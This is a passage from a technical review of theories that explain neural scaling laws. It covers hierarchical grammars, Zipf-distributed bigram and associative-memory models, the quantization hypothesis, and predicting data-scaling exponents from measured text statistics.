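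Replacing "cb" with "bc" would not change the prediction, since both come from Y. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues call such sequences synonyms. A learner can find them without seeing the tree. If the string starts with "bc" or "cb", the last token is "c" half the time, while if it starts with "ab" or "ba", the last token is "b" half the time. Pairs with the same statistics probably come from the same hidden symbol. Once the learner has replaced each pair with its hidden symbol, the string is half as long, and the learner can repeat the procedure one level up.

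### How correlations weaken with distance

This strategy depends on correlations that become weaker for tokens further apart in the tree. In the small grammar, an "a" just before the last token lowers the probability of another "a" from 1/3 to 0. An "a" at the start of the string changes the probability of any last token by at most 1/12.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculated the size of this effect for random grammars. For tokens $\mu$ and $\nu$ at two positions, the correlation is the difference between their joint probability and the value expected by chance, $C(\mu,\nu)=P(\mu,\nu)-P(\mu)P(\nu)$. Let $\ell$ be the number of levels from the tokens up to their lowest common ancestor. A simplified argument gives the main part of the result:

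1. There are $v$ choices for the common ancestor and $m$ for its rule. Each of the $\ell-1$ levels below adds a choice among $m$ rules on both branches. This makes $v\,m^{2\ell-1}$ ways of generating the two tokens.
2. There are $v^2$ possible pairs of tokens, so each pair has $n=m^{2\ell-1}/v$ ways on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about $\sqrt n$, which is a relative variation of $1/\sqrt n$.
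3. An average pair has probability $1/v^2$. Multiplying this by the relative variation gives the typical correlation:

$$C_\ell\approx\frac1{v^2}\sqrt{\frac{v}{m^{2\ell-1}}}=\frac1{\sqrt{v^3m^{2\ell-1}}}$$

The full calculation, which is exact for large $v$ and $m$, adds a factor of $\sqrt{1-f}$. If $f=1$, every string is possible and the correlations vanish.

Each additional level divides the correlation by $m$ and multiplies the distance $t$ between the tokens by about $s$. Over many levels, the correlation therefore falls roughly as $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta=\log m/\log s$. Nested rules can thus produce power-law decay, which is hard to reconcile with a short memory.

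### How much text each level requires

A learner has to estimate these correlations from a finite number $P$ of strings. A pair of tokens with probability $1/v^2$ occurs about $P/v^2$ times, give or take the square root of this number, so the estimated probability is off by about $1/(v\sqrt P)$. The learner can detect a correlation only if it is larger than this error. Setting the two equal gives the number of examples at which level $\ell$ becomes learnable:

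$$P_\ell=\frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-f}$$

Each level therefore requires $m^2$ times as much data as the level below. The next table applies the formula to a grammar from Cagnetta and Wyart's experiments, with $v=32$, $m=8$, $s=2$ and $L=3$. The losses are upper bounds on what a model can achieve with the given context, calculated from the average number of tokens that could still come next.

| Levels learned | Preceding tokens used | Examples needed | Upper bound on the lowest loss (nats) |
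|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 3.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 341 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 3 | about 22,000 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 7 | about 1.4 million | 0.54 |

A learner that only counted whole strings would have to see most of the 67 million strings in this language. The advantage grows quickly with depth, because a fourth level would raise the threshold to 89 million examples but the number of strings to about $10^{15}$.

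The formula also predicts a scaling law. At deeper levels, each new level multiplies the excess loss by about $f$ and the required data by $m^2$. Over many levels, the steps add up to a power law, $P^{-\alpha}$, with

$$\alpha=\frac{\log(1/f)}{2\log m}$$

which is 1/3 for this grammar. Here the data-scaling exponent follows from the rules of the language.

The derivation determines when the training data contain enough information, but it does not describe the loss as a function of the weights. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that they have not proved that gradient descent uses the information at that point. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) addresses this problem for deep convolutional networks that learn from labelled strings. It argues that each layer can learn usable substitutes for the rules of one level of the grammar.

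### Why depth matters

In the original experiments by Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, the network did not predict tokens. The top symbol was one of $n_c$ classes, and the network had to identify the class from the string. The same comparison of correlations with sampling error gives a threshold of

$$P^*\simeq n_c\,m^L=n_c\,d^{\,\log m/\log s}$$

The number of examples needed is a power of the string length $d$, while the number of possible strings grows exponentially with $d$. With eight classes, $v=m=8$, $s=2$ and $L=3$, the threshold is 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible strings. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues trained convolutional networks with $L+1$ layers and recorded how many training examples it took for the error to fall below a tenth of the error from guessing. The results agreed closely with the formula for various combinations of $v$, $m$ and $L$.

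Networks with only two layers did far worse. In a test on strings of four tokens, they needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of strings. Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples if they trained in the "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. A network in this regime behaves like a kernel method, which compares inputs with a fixed measure of similarity and so cannot learn that two sequences are synonyms.

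Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism directly by choosing rules for which no short sequence of tokens is correlated with the class. Although the hierarchy was still present and the networks still had the right architecture for it, even after training on more than 90% of all strings, the networks mostly did little better than guessing on the rest. This is strong evidence that they depend on such correlations to find the hierarchy.

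### Tests on next tokens and on real text

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers to predict the last token of strings from the grammar in the table. The loss fell in steps, at roughly the predicted numbers of examples. When they shortened the context to three tokens, the loss followed the first two steps and then levelled off, as expected.

They also looked inside convolutional networks trained on a four-level grammar. For each hidden symbol, they compared the effects of two changes, one that replaced the symbol and one that kept it but used a different synonym. Near each threshold, deeper layers became insensitive to the choice of synonym at the corresponding level but still responded to a change of symbol.

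No one knows the values of $v$ and $m$ for English, or whether such numbers exist. But part of the argument requires only the decay of correlations, which researchers can measure. If correlations fall with distance $t$ as $t^{-\beta}$, then $P$ examples are enough to detect them up to a distance proportional to $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. A model that sees only $t$ characters of context should therefore stop benefiting from more data once $P$ reaches some multiple of $t^{2\beta}$.

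Cagnetta and Wyart tested this on lines from Shakespeare's plays and on Wikipedia articles, treating each character as a token. They measured $2\beta$ at about 2.8 for Shakespeare and 3.1 for Wikipedia, so doubling the context should raise the saturation point by a factor of about 7 and 8.6, respectively. They trained transformers with different context lengths, and the losses levelled off where predicted. When rescaled by these exponents, the curves for different context lengths coincided.

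This confirms how the saturation point depends on context length, but the rate at which the loss falls before that point was still fitted. (A later section covers a prediction of this rate from measured statistics.) The models were small, with at most about ten million parameters. The power law probably holds only over short distances, because Scheibner and colleagues found that correlations in web text decay far more slowly beyond the first 5 to 10 characters.

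### Transformers and convolutional networks

The threshold $P_\ell$ assumes that the learner compares the last token with other visible tokens. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, noticed that a convolutional network can do better because it applies the same weights at every position. Once it has learned the synonyms close to the last token, it can recognise them everywhere in the string. It can then compare the last token with hidden symbols, which are closer to it in the tree and so more strongly correlated with it. Each further level should therefore require only $m$ times as much data, compared with $m^2$ for a transformer, and the exponent should double:

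$$\alpha_{\text{transformer}}=\frac{\log(1/f)}{2\log m},\qquad\alpha_{\text{convolutional}}=\frac{\log(1/f)}{\log m}$$

For $v=16$, $m=4$ and $s=2$, the exponent is 0.5 for a transformer and 1 for a convolutional network. Ten times as much data should therefore reduce the transformer's excess loss by a factor of 3.2 and the convolutional network's by a factor of 10.

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues tested this prediction with four-layer networks on strings of 16 tokens, using 128 new strings at each training step. The losses followed the predicted power laws for several values of $v$ and $m$. The convolutional networks used a simpler optimizer than the transformers, so the team also trained a transformer with the simpler one. This delayed the transformer's progress by a constant factor but did not change the exponent.

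A third type of network, the locally connected network, supported the explanation. It has the same layout as a convolutional network but learns separate weights for each position. Locally connected networks kept up with the convolutional network for the first two steps, then slowed and followed the same curve as the transformer, apart from a constant factor.

Convolutional networks are unlikely to keep their advantage on real text, because their layers matched the fixed tree exactly. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues suggest that attention might be better suited to trees of varying shape. Two architectures had different exponents on the same distribution, which matters more for analytical interpretability because it is further evidence that the data alone do not determine the scaling law.

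### Rules with unequal frequencies

All of these calculations assume equally likely rules, whereas natural language has a few very common constructions and many rare ones. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies rules whose frequencies follow a power law. In classification, the learning curve becomes a power law whose exponent depends on the rule frequencies, while the hierarchy contributes only a large constant factor. In next-token prediction, the frequencies change the local details of the curve but not its overall exponent.

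If this holds for real text, a theory of the data-scaling exponent could ignore how often each construction occurs. The evidence is limited to a simple case in which the power law applied at just one level of the hierarchy, according to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026).

### Grammars that are hard to parse

Anyone who knows the rules of the random hierarchy model can work out the tree from the bottom up, one short sequence at a time. This does not work for the grammars in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Their rules produce two or three symbols, so the boundaries between groups are not fixed, and different hidden symbols can produce the same sequence. Parsing a string therefore generally requires dynamic programming, which finds the symbols that could have generated each short stretch and combines the results into longer stretches.

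Their hardest grammar has seven levels, with three symbols at each level below the root and three or four rules for each hidden symbol. Half of its strings are longer than 247 tokens. A grammar derived from a collection of parsed English sentences produces strings that average 28 tokens, and models with about 100,000 parameters could learn it.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models the size of GPT-2 small, with 86 million parameters, on 4.9 billion tokens from each grammar. Because they knew the correct probabilities, they could measure the excess loss directly. On the hardest grammar, the KL divergence was 0.0004 per token for a model whose attention uses the relative distance between tokens, and about ten times higher for the original GPT-2 design, which uses absolute positions.

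To find out whether the models represented the tree, the researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer to identify the hidden symbols above each token. The probe could combine activations from all positions in the string. The table gives its accuracy for the hardest grammar.

| Model | Level just above the tokens | Middle level | Level just below the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative attention | 100% | 94.8% | 93.5% |
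| Fixed, uniform attention | 100% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Untrained | 71.3% | 44.6% | 68.6% |

The models received no information about hidden symbols during training, so they must have learned to represent them from next-token prediction. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a token at the end of a group tends to attend to the ends of neighbouring groups, which is where dynamic programming would look up earlier results. They consider this strong evidence that the models use a method similar to dynamic programming, although they think identifying the exact algorithm is nearly impossible.

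The model in the second row of the table weakens this argument somewhat. Each of its attention heads averages a fixed number of preceding tokens, so it can't single out the ends of groups, yet the probe recovered the hidden symbols just as well. The attention pattern may still help with prediction, since this model's KL divergence was nearly three times that of the model with relative attention.

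Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how well the models handle errors by randomly replacing 15% of the tokens at the start of a string. Models trained only on correct strings completed about 30% of these beginnings grammatically. When the training data contained similar errors, the rate rose to 60–82%, depending on the type of error.

### What the grammars leave out

In a context-free grammar, once a hidden symbol is known, the tokens below it are independent of the rest of the text. This makes reference hard to represent. If a story introduces a character called Maria, the grammar can make her name more likely ten pages later only if the hidden symbols connecting the two passages encode it. A grammar with a few dozen symbols has too few to do this. The rules of the grammars in these experiments also determine only which strings are possible. The strings don't describe anything, so nothing in them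 corresponds to the fact that a dropped glass is likely to break.

These grammars are incomplete even as models of syntax. Cagnetta and Wyart note that context-free rules cover most but not all constructions in natural languages. The random hierarchy model also excludes sentences with two readings, such as "I saw the man with the telescope", and gives every sentence the same tree. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) allows trees of different shapes, but they all have the same depth.

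Two qualitative predictions have matched results on natural text. Correlations fall roughly as a power of distance, which other researchers have also found for syllables, words and parts of speech. The amount of data a model can use grows with its context length in the predicted way, at least in small models. There is also some evidence that language models represent syntactic trees, since linear probes of BERT, an early language model, can approximately recover the distance between two words in the parse tree.

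The separate steps in the loss are probably specific to the artificial data. They follow from steps in the correlations, which Cagnetta and Wyart attribute to the fixed tree and the equally likely, unambiguous rules. A network trained on real text also may not have to discover the hierarchy at all. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler rule without a hierarchy, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical grammar.

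## Assuming Zipf-distributed tokens in bigram and associative-memory models

Most of the artificial grammars have realistic nesting but unrealistic frequencies, since all their rules are equally likely. Other theorists use models with hardly any structure, often just one token that predicts the next, but with token frequencies that follow Zipf's law, as they roughly do in text.

Under Zipf's law with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the $k$-th most frequent token has frequency $1/(zk)$, where $z=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{50{,}000}\approx11.4$. The ten most frequent tokens make up 26% of the text, the top 100 make up 46%, and the top 1,000 make up 66%. Each tenfold increase in rank adds about 20% of the text, and a calculation that kept only the top 1,000 tokens would leave out a third of it. If frequencies fell as $1/k^2$ instead, the top ten would make up 94%, and one could safely ignore most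 of the vocabulary.

### Training steps in a linear bigram model

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculated how this tail affects training. Their model predicts the next token from the current one using a $d\times d$ matrix $W$, where $d$ is the size of the vocabulary. If $\pi_i$ is the frequency of token $i$ and $\pi_{j|i}$ is the probability that token $j$ follows it, the squared loss is

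$$L(W)=L^*+\frac12\sum_i\pi_i\sum_j\big(W_{ij}-\pi_{j|i}\big)^2$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. This is an exact loss expression for any text, and it requires only pair counts. The best weights are obviously $W_{ij}=\pi_{j|i}$, which one could get by counting, so the interesting question is how long training takes to find them.

Starting from $W=0$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the errors in row $i$ by $1-\eta\pi_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Kunstner and Bach set $\eta=1/\pi_1$, so the factor for the $k$-th most frequent token is $1-1/k$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, gradient descent learns the most frequent token's row in one step but reduces the errors in the rarest token's row by only 0.002% per step.

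To add up the rows, they assume that the probabilities of the tokens that can follow a given token also obey Zipf's law, once sorted. The order can differ from token to token. All rows then start with the same squared error, and the fraction of the excess loss that remains after $t$ steps is

$$r(t)=\frac1z\sum_{k=1}^d\frac1k\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^{2t}$$

The last factor is close to 0 for ranks far below $2t$ and close to 1 for ranks far above it. What remains is therefore roughly the share of the text made up of tokens with ranks above $2t$, or $1-\log(2t)/\log d$. Setting this equal to a target $\varepsilon$ gives

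$$t\approx\tfrac12\,d^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

Halving the excess loss takes a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt d$, but removing nearly all of it takes a number almost proportional to $d$.

Kunstner and Bach also solved the problem for frequencies proportional to $1/k^\alpha$. The table applies the corresponding sums to a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Share of the ten most frequent tokens | Share of the rarer half | Steps to remove 90% of the excess loss | Growth of the steps with $d$ |
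|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 29% | about 140 | $d^{0.5}$ |
| 1 | 26% | 6% | about 5,500 | $d^{0.9}$ |
| 2 | 94% | 0.001% | about 14 | none |

An exponent of 1 is the hard case because the tokens in the tail are rare but still important. At $\alpha=0.5$, the most frequent token is only 224 times as common as the rarest, so gradient descent soon fits every row. At $\alpha=2$, it never fits the rows for the rarest tokens, but those tokens hardly ever occur. The growth rates hold in the limit of large vocabularies, which the model approaches slowly when $\alpha=1$, so the simple formula would give 8,500 steps instead of 5,500.

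Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. Kunstner and Bach used sign descent as a simpler stand-in. It moves every weight by the same amount $\eta$ in whichever direction reduces the loss, so the rows of rare tokens change as fast as those of frequent ones. But the weights overshoot their targets and keep oscillating, with a typical error of $\eta/2$.

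A rough version of their calculation goes as follows. The largest target in each row is $1/z$, so reaching it in $t$ steps requires $\eta=1/(zt)$. The $d$ weights in the row then end with a total squared error of about $d\eta^2/4$, compared with $\frac1{z^2}\sum_k\frac1{k^2}\approx1.64/z^2$ at the start. The remaining fraction is

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{d}{6.6\,t^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t\approx0.39\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$$

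For 50,000 tokens, sign descent takes about 280 steps to remove 90% of the excess loss and about 870 to remove 99%, while gradient descent takes about 5,500 and 35,000. The better optimizer depends on the token frequencies, since at $\alpha=2$ gradient descent removes 90% in only 14 steps and sign descent needs about 340.

The loss curves for both optimizers came close to the predictions on bigram counts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with a vocabulary of 32,000. The number of steps also grew with vocabulary size at about the predicted rates, with the constant factors fitted to the data. This is good evidence that the frequency assumptions are accurate enough for real pair counts. Earlier research had found that much of Adam's advantage in transformers comes from the first and last layers, whose weights belong to individual tokens, and the bigram model offers an explanation.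 But the derivation assumes squared loss instead of cross-entropy and training on the whole corpus at every step, and it leaves out Adam's momentum.

### Word vectors that depend on frequency

The bigram model has a separate weight for every pair of tokens, so it has no word vectors. In *Feature Collapse*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2024) derived word vectors for a two-layer network and words of unequal frequency. Each word belongs to a concept, such as vegetables, dairy or meat, and each class is a fixed sequence of concepts. Replacing "potato" with "lettuce" never changes the class of a sentence, so one might expect the network to give both words the same vector.

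The first layer looks up a vector for each word, and the second computes a score for each class from all the vectors in the sentence. Training minimizes the cross-entropy plus a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. In the solution that Laurent and colleagues derived, all the words of a concept have vectors in the same direction, but their lengths $r_\beta$ satisfy

$$\frac{\lambda}{L}\,\frac{r_\beta}{c}\left(n-1+\exp\Big(\frac{n}{n-1}\,c\,r_\beta\Big)\right)=\mu_\beta$$

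Here $\mu_\beta$ is the frequency of word $\beta$ within its concept, $n$ is the number of concepts, $L$ is the number of words in a sentence, and a second equation determines the constant $c$. The left side grows with $r_\beta$, so more frequent words have longer vectors. With three concepts, if the rarest word has $c\,r_\beta=1$, a word 400 times as frequent has a vector 4.3 times as long. Two words with the same role therefore have different representations only because one is rarer.

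Adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales every vector to the same mean and spread, removes this difference. Laurent and colleagues proved that the words of a concept then share one vector at a global minimum of the population loss, whatever their frequencies. Without LayerNorm, they proved only that the gradient is zero at the solution above, and they conjecture that this solution is a minimum. Both proofs assume that the classes are arranged symmetrically.

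The difference matters when training data are scarce. Laurent and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 classes, with 400 words per concept and Zipf-distributed word frequencies. With five examples per class, test accuracy was 45% without LayerNorm and 100% with it. With 500 examples per class, both networks reached 100%. When all words were equally frequent, the theory predicted a vector length of 1.42, and the trained network's vectors averaged 1.41.

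The experiments also included small transformers, which use LayerNorm. In a classification task with Zipf-distributed words, the vectors of words from the same concept nearly coincided, as the theory for LayerNorm would suggest. The transformers were tested on next-token prediction only with equally frequent words, so next-token prediction with Zipf-distributed words, the setting closest to a real language model, remains untested.

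### Associative memories

In an associative memory, a single matrix stores many pairs of inputs and answers, such as countries and their capitals. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, by Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, studies such a memory with Zipf-distributed inputs. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), which builds on this model, the matrix is

$$M=\sum_i q(i)\,e_i\,u_{f(i)}^\top$$

where $e_i$ is the vector of input $i$, $u_{f(i)}$ is the vector of its correct answer, and $q(i)$ is the strength with which the memory stores the pair. To recall an answer, the memory picks the $y$ with the highest score $e_i^\top Mu_y$. If all the vectors were at right angles, recall would always be correct, but a memory with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such vectors.

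The test error after $T$ training examples is roughly

$$T^{-(1-1/\alpha)}+d^{-c_q}$$

for frequencies proportional to $1/k^\alpha$ with $\alpha>1$. The first term comes from inputs that have not yet occurred in training. An input typically appears once its frequency is above $1/T$, so the unseen inputs are those with ranks above about $T^{1/\alpha}$, and their total frequency is proportional to $T^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$. The second term comes from interference between stored pairs, and its exponent $c_q$ depends on the choice of strengths.

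The strengths $q(i)$ affect which pairs the memory can recall correctly. Two random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in absolute value. If $q(i)$ is proportional to frequency under Zipf's law, with $q=1$ for the most frequent input, that input's answer also receives a score of about $\pm0.03$ when the memory looks up any other input. The correct answer for the input at rank $k$ scores only about $1/k$, so beyond about rank 30, the most frequent input's answer can outscore the correct one. In a 50,000-token vocabulary, tokens beyond that rank make up almost two thirds of the text. Equal strengths make rare pairs easier to recall, but then all 50,000 pairs interfere at full strength.

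### The quantization hypothesis

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extend this kind of reasoning from tokens to skills in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that a network's knowledge consists of discrete chunks, called quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. They also assume that the use frequencies follow a power law, $p_k\propto k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$.

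If a model has learned the first $n$ quanta, its excess loss comes from the rest and is proportional to $\sum_{k>n}k^{-\alpha}$, or roughly $n^{-(\alpha-1)}$. If each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the number of parameters $N$. If a network has to encounter each quantum a fixed number of times to learn it, $n$ is proportional to $D^{1/\alpha}$, where $D$ is the amount of training data. This gives

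$$\text{excess loss}\propto N^{-(\alpha-1)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\text{excess loss}\propto D^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$$

depending on whether parameters or data are the bottleneck. The exponent $1-1/\alpha$ is the same as for the associative memory. It is also how fast the loss of the linear bigram model falls with the number of gradient-descent steps when $\alpha>1$. In all three cases, the remaining loss is the total frequency of everything not yet learned.

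The exponents become zero at $\alpha=1$, so Zipf's law in its plain form doesn't produce a power law in these models, consistent with the logarithm in the bigram calculation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) raises this objection to the quantization model, since the loss of real networks clearly improves with size. It also reports that the model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with the number of training steps. Supporters can reply that quanta are not tokens and may have a steeper distribution, but someone would then have to measure that distribution.

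Michaud and colleagues used the gradients of language models to group predictions into skills. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills followed a power law that matched the models' scaling exponent. But that exponent may be wrong, because their fit left out the constant for irreducible loss. When Barkeshli and colleagues included it and refitted the losses of the same models, the Pythia family, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two.

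Others have questioned the remaining assumptions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, which supports the hypothesis, but it also suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel instead of one after another. The bigram model also learns this way, since every row improves at each step, but at different rates. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) replaces the power law with an exponential distribution of barriers that training has to overcome, which produces power-law waiting times.

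### From Zipf's law to a bound on the loss

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derived a scaling law without assuming any particular network. His main example is the Santa Fe process. Each of its tokens is a pair $(K,Z_K)$, where $K$ is the number of a fact and $Z_K$ is a bit that records whether the fact is true. The bits are random coin flips, but they never change, so the token $(5,1)$ can never appear in the same text as $(5,0)$. The numbers $K$ are independent and have frequencies proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha>1$. The argument has three steps, with $\beta=1/\alpha$:

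1. The number of different facts mentioned in the first $t$ tokens grows as $t^\beta$. This is Heaps' law, which linguists know from the growth of vocabulary in long texts.
2. The first mention of a fact adds one bit of uncertainty, and later mentions add none. The total entropy of $t$ tokens therefore exceeds $ht$ by an amount proportional to $t^\beta$, where $h$ is the entropy per token in an infinitely long text. This is a form of Hilberg's hypothesis.
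3. After training on $t$ tokens, a model still has to guess the bits of facts it has not seen. The next token mentions such a fact with a probability proportional to $t^{-(1-\beta)}$, so the model's loss must exceed $h$ by at least a constant times this amount.

The third step holds for any learner and any source of text that satisfies Hilberg's hypothesis in a suitable form. The second step is more restrictive because it requires text to consist of references to facts, none of which a reader can infer from the others. Real facts are related, so someone who reads that a town is in France can guess its currency without having seen the two mentioned together. Dębowski regards the process as an abstraction and considers relaxing this assumption an important open problem.

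The result gives only an upper limit on how fast the loss can fall, which is a data-scaling exponent of $1-\beta$. Dębowski cites an estimate of $\beta\approx0.8$ for natural language, obtained by compressing corpora of billions of tokens. This would limit the exponent to 0.2, so ten times as much data would reduce the excess loss by at most 37%.

An early study of language models reported an exponent of 0.095, which is within the limit. But Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the published losses of the Chinchilla models with a separate irreducible constant for each model size, and got exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, which exceed the limit. The two kinds of exponent are not strictly comparable, because the fitted constant includes the error of a model of limited size, whereas the limit concerns the excess over the true entropy, which nobody knows. If the constant is too high, the fitted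 exponent is too. The compression estimate of $\beta$ could also be wrong.

### Power-law scaling without a power law in the data

The random-graph experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues more directly challenges the idea that Zipf's law causes scaling. They trained transformers on random walks that contain no power laws, yet the loss fell approximately as a power of both model size and the amount of data. The results were qualitatively similar on a "scale-free" graph, in which the number of neighbours per node follows a power law.

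| Training sequences | Power law in the token statistics | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | No | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,000 nodes | No | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| The same size, with unequal transition probabilities | No | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Bigrams from web text | Yes | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Web text | Yes | 0.50 | 0.41 |

For the graph with 8,000 nodes, a power law fitted the data-scaling curves with 24 times less squared error than an exponential, and the model-size curves with about 7 times less. But an exponential is a fairly weak alternative, and a curve can resemble a power law over a limited range without being one. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the fitted exponents depended on the range included in the fit, and that the random-graph results required a careful search for good training settings. They suggest that the power law in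 model size might disappear with the best possible optimizer for each model size. The results for real text seemed less sensitive to the training settings, but the fitted exponents still depended on the range, and a power law did not fit the real-text results clearly better than the random-walk results.

These results show that power-law scaling does not require Zipf-distributed data. The grammars with equally likely rules had already produced power laws from their hierarchy, and Liu and colleagues found a $1/m$ law from superposition for many different feature frequencies. Several mechanisms can evidently produce the same curve, so its shape alone is not evidence for any of them.

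Zipf's law could still affect the exponents. The data exponent is lower for the bigrams of web text than for the random graphs, as one would expect if a heavy tail slows learning. But the bigram graph has about 33 million edges, compared with 50,000 for the larger random graph in the table, which could also explain the difference. Separating the two effects would require keeping the graph fixed while gradually making the frequencies more unequal. Barkeshli and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind but leave it for future work.

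## Predicting the data-scaling exponent from measured text statistics

In their work on artificial grammars, Cagnetta and Wyart could predict how much text a model with a short context can use before its loss stops falling, but they had to fit the rate at which the loss falls up to that point. In 2026, Cagnetta and colleagues proposed a formula for this rate. It contains two exponents that researchers can measure in natural text, so it doesn't require a grammar or an assumed distribution of word frequencies.

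The reducible part of the loss falls as $P^{-\alpha_D}$, where $P$ is the number of training tokens and $\alpha_D$ is the data-scaling exponent. The theory covers the case in which only the amount of text limits the loss, so a larger model or longer training would not lower it.

### Two statistics of text

The first statistic describes how correlations between tokens weaken with distance. As in the work on grammars, the covariance of two tokens is their joint probability minus the value it would have if they were independent. For each distance $n$, the covariances of all pairs of tokens form a matrix $C(n)$.

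With the vocabulary of 8,192 tokens that Cagnetta and colleagues used, there are 67 million covariances for each distance. They summarize them by the largest singular value of the matrix, $\|C(n)\|$, which measures the strength of its strongest pattern. This value falls roughly as a power of the distance:

$$\|C(n)\|\propto n^{-\beta}$$

The second statistic is the conditional entropy $H_n$, the uncertainty about the next token given the previous $n$. They assume that it follows the general form of Hilberg's hypothesis, $H_n-H_\infty\propto n^{-\gamma}$.

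The exponent $\beta$ determines how much text a model needs to detect an association at a given distance, and $\gamma$ determines how much the model gains from using tokens that far back.

### From sampling noise to the exponent

As with the artificial grammars, a learner can detect an association at distance $n$ only if it is stronger than the sampling noise, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt P$:

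$$n^{-\beta}>\frac{c}{\sqrt P}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n^*(P)\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Here $c$ is an unknown constant and $n^*$ is the usable context, the largest distance at which earlier tokens improve the prediction. The model's input may include tokens from further back, but there is too little training text to learn how they affect the next token.

Now suppose that the model makes the best possible use of the tokens within $n^*$ and ignores the rest. Its loss is then $H_{n^*}$, and inserting the formula for $n^*$ gives

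$$L(P)-H_\infty\propto\big(P^{1/(2\beta)}\big)^{-\gamma}=P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, $\gamma=0.325$ and $\beta=0.88$, so the predicted exponent is $0.325/1.76\approx0.185$. Ten times as much text lengthens the usable context by a factor of $10^{1/1.76}\approx3.7$, for example from 10 tokens to 37. This cuts the reducible loss to $3.7^{-0.325}\approx0.65$ of its previous value. Halving the reducible loss takes about 43 times as much text.

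A real model also makes mistakes within its usable context. Let $\delta$ be the exponent with which the errors at a fixed distance fall once that distance has become usable. The $n$-th token back is worth $H_{n-1}-H_n$, which is proportional to $n^{-\gamma-1}$, so using it badly adds roughly

$$\mathcal E_n(P)\propto n^{-\gamma-1}\Big(\frac{n^{2\beta}}{P}\Big)^{\delta}$$

to the loss. Adding this up over all distances from 1 to $n^*$ gives the full prediction:

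$$\alpha_D=\min\Big\{\delta,\ \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}\Big\}$$

If $\delta$ is larger than $\gamma/(2\beta)$, the errors at any fixed distance vanish faster than the loss as a whole. Most of the remaining error then comes from distances that have only just become usable. This error changes the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent, which depends only on the text. If $\delta$ is smaller, the exponent is $\delta$, and the text statistics no longer predict it. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that deep language models learn fast enough to be in the first case.

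The formula also agrees with the random hierarchy model, in which $\beta=\log m/\log s$ and $\gamma=\log(1/f)/\log s$, so $\gamma/(2\beta)$ equals the transformer exponent derived from the rules. The formula does not predict the loss or the length of the usable context, because both depend on unknown constants.

### Measurements and trained models

Cagnetta and colleagues calculated the covariances by counting pairs of tokens in the training text and estimated the conditional entropies from the losses of trained models. They measured how a model's loss varied with the number of preceding tokens and fitted a power law to the part of this curve that no longer changed with more training data.

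| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Usable context after a tenfold increase in text | 3.7 times as long | 3.4 times as long |
| Reducible loss after a tenfold increase in text | 65% | 72% |

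To test the prediction, they trained a separate model from scratch for each amount of text. Most were GPT-2-style transformers with 12 layers and about 98 million parameters. For WikiText they also tried versions with 274 million and 600 million parameters. They trained one variant with absolute position embeddings and another with rotary embeddings, which encode relative positions. For TinyStories they added a reduced version of LLaMA-3.2-1B. For each amount of data, they tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of passes through the text, and checked whether larger models did better. They trained GPT-2-style models for between 8 and 20 passes, and LLaMA-style models for up to 64.

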